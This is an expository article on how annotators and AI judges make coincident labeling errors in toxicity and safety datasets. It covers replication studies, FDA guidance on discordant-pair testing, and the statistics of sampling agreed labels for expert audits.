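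Labels can be highly repeatable and still be wrong. If most annotators in the pool make the same mistake about an item, the formula counts the result as a difference between items, just as it would count a correct judgment.

For majority votes, which have no such formula, Wong and Paritosh suggest resampling: a developer randomly redraws each item's labels from those already collected, with repeats allowed, and treats the result as a new replication. On the word pairs, this gave a reliability of 0.943. With only a few labels per item, resampling can overestimate reliability because it assumes the observed split matches the split in the whole pool. For averages of five labels and an r of 0.17, the true reliability is about 0.51, but resampling would give about 0.72.

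Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, analyzed repeated labelings of nine datasets, none of which contains harm labels. For five of the datasets, fifteen people watched short news videos and picked the relevant items from a list of events, people, places or organizations. The researchers ran each task three times, at least three months apart. Individual annotators agreed poorly, with reliabilities between 0.25 and 0.44, but the share who picked each item was stable, with a rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.91 between runs. This is close to the 0.83 to 0.92 that the Spearman–Brown formula predicts for groups of 15, although the match may look slightly better than it should because people could take part in more than one run.

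### When a new majority overturns the old one

Averages don't show what happens to close votes. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 inference problems to create a dataset called ChaosNLI. Two-thirds of the problems come from two older collections, SNLI and MNLI, from which they took only problems where exactly three of the five original annotators had chosen the majority label.

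| Source | Problems | How chosen | Original labels | New majority differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1,514 | three of five agreed | 5 | 25.0% |
| MNLI | 1,599 | three of five agreed | 5 | 31.8% |
| αNLI | 1,532 | whole development set | 1 | 10.6% |

Chance would make the new majority differ from the old one about as often as it did, which was on 25% or 32% of problems. Suppose there are only two labels, and the share of the pool that prefers the first is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. When five annotators split three to two, most of the pool prefers the losing label 34% of the time. This comparison is rough, because SNLI and MNLI have three labels and their shares are surely not spread so evenly. Still, the changed labels are no sign that the new annotators thought differently from the old ones.

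In one of the problems, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and annotators must decide whether it follows that she is listening to music. The original annotators voted three to two that it does. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 said that it might or might not be true. If only 7% of a pool thinks the statement follows, three or more of five annotators will say so about 0.3% of the time. In a collection of 10,000 such problems, roughly the size of SNLI's development set, this would happen about 30 times. Selecting the problems with three-to-two votes then produces a sample with a higher share of these cases. The new annotators may also have been stricter, since they had to pass an entry test, which about 40% of applicants failed, and a training phase with known answers.

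The overturned labels make up 3.8% of SNLI's whole development set and 5.1% of MNLI's. Few of the remaining labels would likely change, because nearly all had the support of at least four of five annotators. In a pilot with 50 new labels per problem, Nie and colleagues found that people disagreed much less on problems whose original labels were unanimous than on those in ChaosNLI.

The αNLI problems are closer to an ordinary sample because the researchers relabeled all of them. Each problem asks which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end. Each originally had one label, which contradicted the new majority in about one problem in ten. Annotators were nearly unanimous or sharply divided on most problems, with fewer in between. This kind of spread in difficulty makes errors fall on the same items.

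### Annotators in three cities

A second team from another country might not repeat the first team's judgments. Wong and colleagues tested this with annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. The annotators watched short videos of faces and chose the emotions they saw from a list of 30, or "unsure". The collection has 3.9 million judgments of 38,499 videos, with at most two annotators per video in each city. Annotators in all three cities used the same platform and form.

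The table compares agreement among annotators within each city with cross-kappa, the chance-corrected agreement between cities. It shows cross-kappa before and after adjusting for disagreement within each city.

| Emotion and cities | Reliability in each city | Cross-kappa | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
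| Contentment, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.45 and 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

The normalized figure approximates the correlation between the two cities' averages for each video, after removing the noise from having only two annotators. Wong and colleagues also estimated this correlation with an older method, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.99 across all labels and pairs of cities. The correction matters for awe, because two people barely agree about it beyond chance, whether they live in the same city or one lives in Mexico City and the other in Budapest, yet the two cities' averages are fairly similar.

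Contentment is the more worrying case. People in Kuala Lumpur agreed with one another about it, and so did people in Mexico City, but the two groups applied the label to different faces. Anyone who replicated the Kuala Lumpur labels with more people from Kuala Lumpur would have found them reliable.

Annotators in Kuala Lumpur agreed with each other more than those in the other two cities did on all 31 labels. But Kuala Lumpur's normalized cross-kappa with Budapest was below 0.5 for 16 labels, while Mexico City's was below 0.5 for only one. High reliability may just mean that the annotators are alike. Inel and colleagues examined a fourth labeling, by people from many countries, and found that it had the lowest agreement for almost every emotion.

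Normalized figures become erratic when reliability is close to zero. For example, the value for shame between Mexico City and Budapest is 2.15, above the maximum possible correlation of 1, because the estimated reliability in Mexico City was only 0.02.

### Agreement that comes from being right

A correlation near 1 between two pools' harm shares would make a second team look redundant. But pools also agree because both can tell harmful items from safe ones. To find shared errors, a developer has to look at the harmful and the safe items separately. For the harmful items, Littlewood and Miller's formula becomes

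P(both miss a harmful item) = m_A × m_B + Cov(p_A, p_B among harmful items)

Here m_A and m_B are the shares of harmful items that a single annotator from pool A or pool B, respectively, labels safe. The same formula gives shared false alarms when applied to safe items, using the rates at which annotators wrongly flag them.

Suppose a fifth of all items are harmful. In both pools, 80% of annotators flag each harmful item and 10% flag each safe one. Each item therefore gets the same share of harm labels in both pools, and the normalized cross-kappa is 1. The pools' labels correlate only because both pools flag harmful items more often than safe ones. Among harmful items the covariance is zero, and two annotators, one from each pool, will both miss only 4% of them, as independence predicts.

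Suppose instead that everyone flags the same three-quarters of the harmful items, but only 20% of annotators flag each of the rest, perhaps because those items contain a coded insult. The average annotator still misses 20% of harmful items, and the normalized cross-kappa is still 1. But on average, two annotators now miss the same 16% of harmful items, four times as many as before.

### Toxic comments, labeled again

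In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), Arhin, Baldini and colleagues relabeled 100 random items from each of three collections: HateXplain, the Jigsaw news comments, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a set of posts that may express prejudice. The five researchers did the labeling themselves under new guidelines, though only three labeled the Social Bias Inference Corpus posts. They gave each item three labels: a strict label based only on whether the text contained an offensive word, a relaxed label that allowed for context and implied meaning, and an in-group label for the case where the writer belongs to the group in question.

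| Agreement with the original label | Strict | Relaxed | In-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 77% | 80% | 78% |
| Jigsaw comments | 91% | 92% | 92% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 54% | 86% | 84% |

The Jigsaw comments seem to replicate best, but only nine of the 100 had been labeled offensive, so a team that called every comment normal would have scored 91%. The published counts imply that only four of those nine were labeled offensive again under the relaxed label. This corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46, though that figure is very uncertain with so few offensive comments. When a dataset has little toxic content, a second labeling can look far more successful overall than it was on the toxic items.

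In the third collection, changing the instructions affected the labels more than changing the annotators did. The same three researchers labeled the posts under a strict rule and a relaxed one, and the two sets of labels agreed on only 59% of posts, because many prejudiced jokes contain no offensive word. The relaxed labels matched the original ones on 86%. When members of the team labeled these posts twice, at least a week apart, they matched their own earlier labels 86 to 91% of the time on average. The researchers therefore disagreed with the original annotators hardly more than they disagreed with their own earlier labels, though a sample of 100 posts is too small to confirm this.

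A larger replication used the same instructions with different annotators. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three pools of Americans rate the same 25,500 Jigsaw comments. They sampled a third of the comments for mentions of African Americans and another third for mentions of LGBTQ people. One pool was made up of African American raters, one of LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of people who identified as neither. Five people from each pool rated each comment from −2 ("very toxic") to 1 ("not toxic").

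The pools were almost equally strict overall. The odds that the control pool rated a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.99 times those of the African American pool, and the second difference was not statistically significant. But each specialized pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on about 12% of comments. On this scale, such a gap means the stricter pool's average was "unsure" or more toxic. The differences went in both directions, so they nearly cancel out in the overall rates.

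Some of these gaps must be due to chance, since each average comes from five people's ratings. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, two teams of five from the same pool will differ by a point or more over 10% of the time. Most comments were probably less divisive than that, so chance is unlikely to explain the full 12%. The topics also suggest a real difference between pools. Of the comments with a large gap, 71% mentioned one of the identity groups, compared with about half of those with no gap. A second team from another pool may therefore catch mistakes that a second team from the same pool would repeat. The number is unknown because the study has no outside reference label for deciding which pool was right.

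### Teams that are less separate than they seem

The formulas for two teams assume that each team is a separate random draw, but the teams may share a vendor, a trainer or a set of guidelines. The difficulty θ(x) already includes the effect of shared guidelines, but not that of a shared trainer, because another trainer might have explained the same guidelines differently.

Suppose the guidelines are unclear about some item. Half of all trainers would explain it correctly, after which 10% of annotators get it wrong, and the other half would explain it wrongly, after which 90% do. The item's difficulty across the whole pool is 0.5. Two teams of five with separate trainers are both wrong 25% of the time. If they share a trainer, they are both wrong 49% of the time. For two single annotators, the general rule is

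P(both wrong on x) = θ(x)² + variance of difficulty between trainers

which comes to 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 in this example. It is Eckhardt and Lee's argument again, with trainers in place of inputs. A developer cannot estimate the extra term from labels collected under one trainer, however many there are.

The three rater pools in Goyal and colleagues' study had much in common. One company recruited all of them from people aged 18 to 35 and gave candidates the same 50 test questions. Candidates saw an explanation after each wrong answer. They needed at least 75% accuracy to qualify, and higher scores improved their chances of selection. The researchers left ambiguous examples about the two identity groups out of the test to avoid teaching one view of them, but the test may have made the pools rate other kinds of comments more similarly. Raters could also discuss the task in a chatroom.

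Training and selection are common in newer datasets too. For *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), students from several backgrounds received detailed instructions and three rounds of training before they labeled toxicity, and reached a reliability of 0.56. For *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), annotators rated sentences from reviews of scientific papers, discussed their disagreements and could change their answers. The researchers then kept the two annotators who agreed most to label a larger set of 300 sentences, and built their test set only from sentences on which the annotators agreed. Each step is reasonable, but together they remove disagreement whether or not they remove error. A second team that followed the same process separately could well interpret the same items differently.

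Teams can also share a labeling model. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a language model labeled conversations between software developers, and two of the researchers reviewed 1,874 conversations that an automatic check had flagged. They changed 169 labels (9%), 155 of them from non-toxic to toxic, so most of the model's errors in this sample were missed harm. The reviewers saw the model's label and explanation as they read, so they were correcting its work rather than labeling separately. To measure consistency, both reviewed 200 of the conversations independently, but a plausible explanation that led one of them to overlook an insult could easily have misled the other.

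Replacing the people with several language models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 MNLI problems from ChaosNLI, with the majority of the 100 human labels as the reference. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.39. By the formula k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 problems, and on 29 of these they gave the same wrong answer. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 votes, although this comparison favors people because their own majority was the reference. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten models, which still makes them equivalent to only about 3.5 votes. The correlation was stronger among the most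 accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports more shared errors among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or architecture. Even a different kind of automated judge may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), general language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialized decision model. The paper suggests several possible causes, including overly literal reading and similar training, but its data cannot separate them.

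## How can coincident labeling errors be measured in practice?

To find coincident errors, someone has to check items on which two annotators or teams agree. Most projects check only the items on which they disagree. In *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media* (2020), pairs of trained annotators labeled 20,000 tweets. Experts settled the 4,478 tweets on which a pair differed, and the agreed labels for the other 15,522 went into the dataset unchanged.

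With only two possible labels, annotators who are both wrong must agree, so a procedure that sends only disagreements to an expert cannot find these errors. The tweets had five categories, so both annotators could be wrong and still disagree. In 347 of the disputed cases (7.7%), the expert chose a category that neither annotator had picked. No expert reviewed the cases where both had picked the same wrong category.

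Newer datasets follow the same practice. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, had three language models label 32,460 conversations. They accepted the 20,133 labels on which all three models agreed and sent the rest to human annotators, whose work they audited daily. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, a senior researcher decided the 152 of 3,600 items on which three annotators gave three different answers, but majority votes stood without this review. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.74 among its experts, but measured it on items whose initial votes had split three ways, so it does not cover items with unanimous votes.

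### A warning from medical testing

Medical researchers often compare a new test with an older, imperfect one and use a third test only where the two disagree. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, advises against using the third test's results to correct the comparison. It points out that when two tests agree, "they may both be wrong". Its guidance gives an example with 220 patients:

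| Results | Patients | Have the condition | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| New test positive, old test negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| New test negative, old test positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Both tests negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The tests disagree on nine patients and are both wrong on seven others. A researcher who uses a third test to check only the nine will find one of the new test's eight errors. If the two tests' errors were independent, both tests would be wrong on fewer than one patient on average. Correcting the old test's results on the nine patients also raises the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. The FDA notes that apparent agreement would rise even if a coin toss replaced the third test.

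According to the FDA, researchers can estimate accuracy without bias only if they apply a reference standard to at least some of the cases on which the tests agree.

Checking only disagreements can work if the developer already knows one team's error rate, e_A. Expert verdicts on the disagreements show how often team A alone was wrong, and the rest of its errors must be coincident:

P(both wrong) = e_A − P(only A wrong)

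*Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* uses outside information in a similar way to compare two versions of a diagnostic model. Experts reviewed only 307 of 4,302 cases. The estimated specificity (the share of negative cases the model correctly calls negative) was 87.5%, close to the 88.9% from a separate validation. The confidence interval was wider, partly because the other inputs were uncertain. For labels, the main risk is that team A's known error rate was measured on easier items.

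### Auditing the agreed items

A developer can audit two teams by sorting the items into those both teams labeled safe, those both labeled harmful, and those they disagreed on. An expert from neither team then labels random samples from all three groups, mixed together, without seeing the teams' labels. Mixing matters because an expert who knows that two teams agreed may hesitate to contradict them. The same expert or panel should label all three groups. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a 2019 review of medical methods, describes the bias that can arise when researchers use different reference standards for different patients.

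Suppose two teams label 100,000 messages. They agree that 90,000 are safe and 4,000 are harmful, and they disagree on 6,000. An expert reads 300 messages from each agreed group and finds three harmful ones in the "both safe" sample and 30 safe ones in the "both harmful" sample. Applied to the full groups, these rates give about 900 missed harmful messages and 400 false alarms, a coincident error rate of 1.3% of all messages.

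A single random sample of 600 agreed messages would have contained only about 26 from the "both harmful" group, too few to estimate the false alarm rate well. Separate samples also make it possible to estimate the share of all harmful messages that both annotators missed. Only 1% of the "both safe" messages, or 900, are harmful, but they make up 12% of all harmful messages if half the disputed messages are also harmful.

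### What published audits cover

Few published checks meet all these conditions. *PlanGuard* (2026) comes close. It uses a dataset of plans for robots and other physical agents, labeled by majority vote among three AI judges. Three human experts relabeled a random 1% of the plans without seeing the judges' labels, and their consensus matched the majority label on 96.0% of them. The remaining 4% includes both unanimous mistakes and two-to-one votes for the wrong label. With separate figures for each, a developer could tell how far to trust unanimous labels.

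In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), every annotator reviewed every majority label and flagged those they disagreed with for group discussion. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, annotators rechecked earlier toxicity labels while marking the toxic words. Such reviews can catch accidental errors on items where annotators agreed, but people who share a misconception will probably approve the labels that result from it.

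Other projects use AI models to choose which agreed labels to recheck. For the JudiBench safety dataset, described in *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), two annotators chose among four ways of handling a request or an answer. They agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 judgments, and an independent model flagged further cases for review. In *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a psychologist reviewed 131 of 600 test items about mental health crises because the human labels differed from the outputs of GPT and Claude models. The other 469 items did not get this review, so errors the models shared with the annotators would have remained.

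*Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) describes a related method that flags a label if a model trained on other data confidently predicts a different one. But if the labels in that other data contain the same misconception, the model may learn it and the method may miss the error.

Checks of this kind can still give a lower bound on the number of wrong labels. The researchers who studied prejudice against East Asians took a set of 2,000 tweets and examined 340 whose labels their classifier had contradicted. They judged that 58 of these labels (17%) were probably wrong. They warn that this percentage does not apply to the whole dataset, because they looked only at tweets the classifier had apparently got wrong. But if their judgments are right, at least 58 of the 2,000 labels (2.9%) were wrong, and any errors the classifier repeated would add to that number.

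Another approach is to write items whose reference labels are fixed in advance. For *HateCheck* (2020), five annotators labeled each of 3,901 short test cases. In 3,879 cases, at least four of the five gave the reference label, so no two of them were both wrong. Any two annotators could therefore both be wrong on at most the other 22 cases, or 0.6% of the total. The researchers intended these cases to be clear, so this figure cannot be used as an estimate of the rate for comments that people post online.

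### How many agreed items must an expert read?

If a share q of agreed items is wrong, a random sample of n contains no errors with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If an expert checks 300 agreed items and finds no errors, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate among agreed items is about 1%. The bound rises to 1.6% with one error and 2.1% with two. The FDA recommends two-sided 95% intervals, which would put the upper limit at about 1.2% when the expert finds no errors.

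| Error share to rule out | Items without an error, 95% confidence | Items without an error, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 460 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 46,000 |

Littlewood and colleagues give the same figures of 4,600 and 46,000 for testing software at 99% confidence. A computer can run that many tests, but an expert who spends two minutes on each conversation would need 1,000 hours to read 30,000 of them.

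A bound of 1% requires far fewer checks. If Mo and colleagues had experts check 300 of the 20,133 labels on which their three models agreed, and the experts found no errors, the upper bound would be 1%, or about 200 wrong labels. People already had to judge 12,327 conversations, so checking 300 labels would add relatively little work.

### Sampling where errors are likely

Developers can estimate coincident errors with fewer expert verdicts if they sample more heavily where those errors are likely. In the example with 100,000 messages, suppose a model scores each "both safe" message for harm. The 9,000 highest-scoring messages contain 810 of the 900 missed harms, and the other 81,000 contain 90. A simple random sample of 1,000 from all 90,000 would estimate the number of missed harms with a standard error of about 280. Taking 500 from each part and scaling each result to the size of its part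 lowers the standard error to about 170. A simple random sample would need nearly 2,900 messages to reach the same standard error.

The developer can sample items by topic instead of by score. If religious insults and coded threats seem to cause most shared mistakes, they can sample more of these items and give each one a correspondingly smaller weight.

Neither method greatly reduces the expert review needed to rule out errors among messages that look harmless. If the expert finds no errors in the 500 low-scoring messages, the upper bound on the error rate among all low-scoring messages is still 0.6%, or about 480 messages. The developer cannot skip these messages, because a model that fails to detect a coded insult will give it a low score.

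### From the test set to ordinary use

A coincident error rate depends on the mix of items. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about software, whose reliability may vary considerably from one user to another. Suppose there are three kinds of items, and a developer wants to know how often two annotators from the same pool will both be wrong.

| Kind of item | Difficulty, θ | Both wrong, θ² | Share of adversarial test set | Share of ordinary traffic |
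|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.01 | 0.01% | 30% | 98% |
| Sarcastic | 0.2 | 4% | 40% | 1.8% |
| Coded threat | 0.6 | 36% | 30% | 0.2% |
| **Coincident error rate** | | | **12.4%** | **0.15%** |

The difficulty of each kind of item is the same in both columns, but coincident errors are about 80 times as common in the adversarial test set, which consists mostly of items meant to defeat a safeguard.

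To reweight an audit, the developer multiplies the coincident error rate for each kind of item, c_k, by that kind's share of the usage distribution, Q(k), and adds the results:

P(both wrong in use) = Σ Q(k) × c_k

The shares come from sorting a random sample of real traffic into the same kinds. The calculation assumes that sarcastic items, for example, are about as difficult in the test set as in real traffic. This assumption often fails for adversarial tests, because their writers choose especially misleading examples.

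The mix also affects the balance between missed harm and false alarms, as it does with the DICES-350 conversations. If the FDA's example had four times as many people without the condition, both tests would give false alarms for the same four people instead of one, but would still miss the same six cases. The overall percentage of coincident errors would fall from 3.2% to 1.4%.

Ordinary traffic consists mainly of plain items, so the precision of the estimate depends heavily on how many plain items the expert has checked. An audit of 1,000 items from the adversarial test set would include only 300 plain ones. Even if the expert found no coincident errors among them, the upper bound for plain items alone would add nearly 1 percentage point to the estimate for ordinary traffic, over six times the true rate of 0.15%. The developer therefore has to audit ordinary items to show that the rate in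 ordinary use is low.

Reweighting cannot help with kinds of item that the sample lacks, because there are no observations to weight. If such items make up 0.5% of traffic and shared errors on the rest amount to 0.15% of traffic, the total could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.65%. Kinds that barely appear are nearly as hard to assess. *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026) measured agreement among four annotators on 158 song segments. So few segments contained casteism (caste-based prejudice) that the paper describes its agreement figures for that category as less stable. An audit of so few examples would also reveal little about shared errors.

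The developer therefore needs to look for new kinds of item in current traffic and report separately any kind the audit did not cover.

### Reporting the result

A report can start by using the disagreement rate alone to calculate a lower bound on coincident errors. In the example with 100,000 messages, the teams disagree on 6%. If the teams are independent draws from the same pool, the Eckhardt–Lee model implies that both are wrong on at least 0.1% of messages. Without that assumption, the lower bound is zero, because the two teams' errors could all fall on different messages.

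Based on expert verdicts, both teams mislabel an estimated 1.3% of messages. Together with the rate at which the teams disagree, this implies that their average error rate is 4.3%. If each team had this error rate and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 0.2% of messages.

The expert may also be wrong. Let f be the share of safe items that the expert calls harmful, and m the share of harmful items that the expert calls safe. If the expert flags a share r of the "both safe" sample, the corrected share of missed harm is

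(r − f) / (1 − m − f)

The expert flagged 1% of the "both safe" sample. If f is 0.5% and m is 5%, the corrected share is about 0.5%. If f is 1%, the expert's false alarms could account for every flag. The correction is large because nearly all the messages in this group are safe, so even a low false-alarm rate produces about as many flags as real harm does. For the "both harmful" sample, the developer swaps f and m and uses the share the expert calls safe.

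The table assumes that f is at most 0.5% and m at most 5%. All figures are percentages of the 100,000 messages.

| | Missed harm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from expert verdicts | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 95% interval, if the expert is always right | 0.2–2.6% | 0.3–0.6% |
| Interval that also allows for expert error | 0–2.7% | 0.1–0.6% |

The interval for missed harm is much wider because 300 messages represent a group of 90,000, so a second audit should take more messages from that group. A second expert could narrow the range for f and m by independently labeling some of the same messages, which should include some that the first expert called safe. Rechecking only the ones the first expert called harmful could lower the estimate of missed harm but never raise it.

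The FDA also recommends giving the counts behind each percentage, such as 3/300, and accounting for everyone in the study. It suggests calculating the figures twice when some results are unclear, once counting them as positive and once as negative. A labeling audit could do the same with "unsure" verdicts. In the example, counting three such verdicts in the "both safe" sample as harmful would double the estimate of missed harm.
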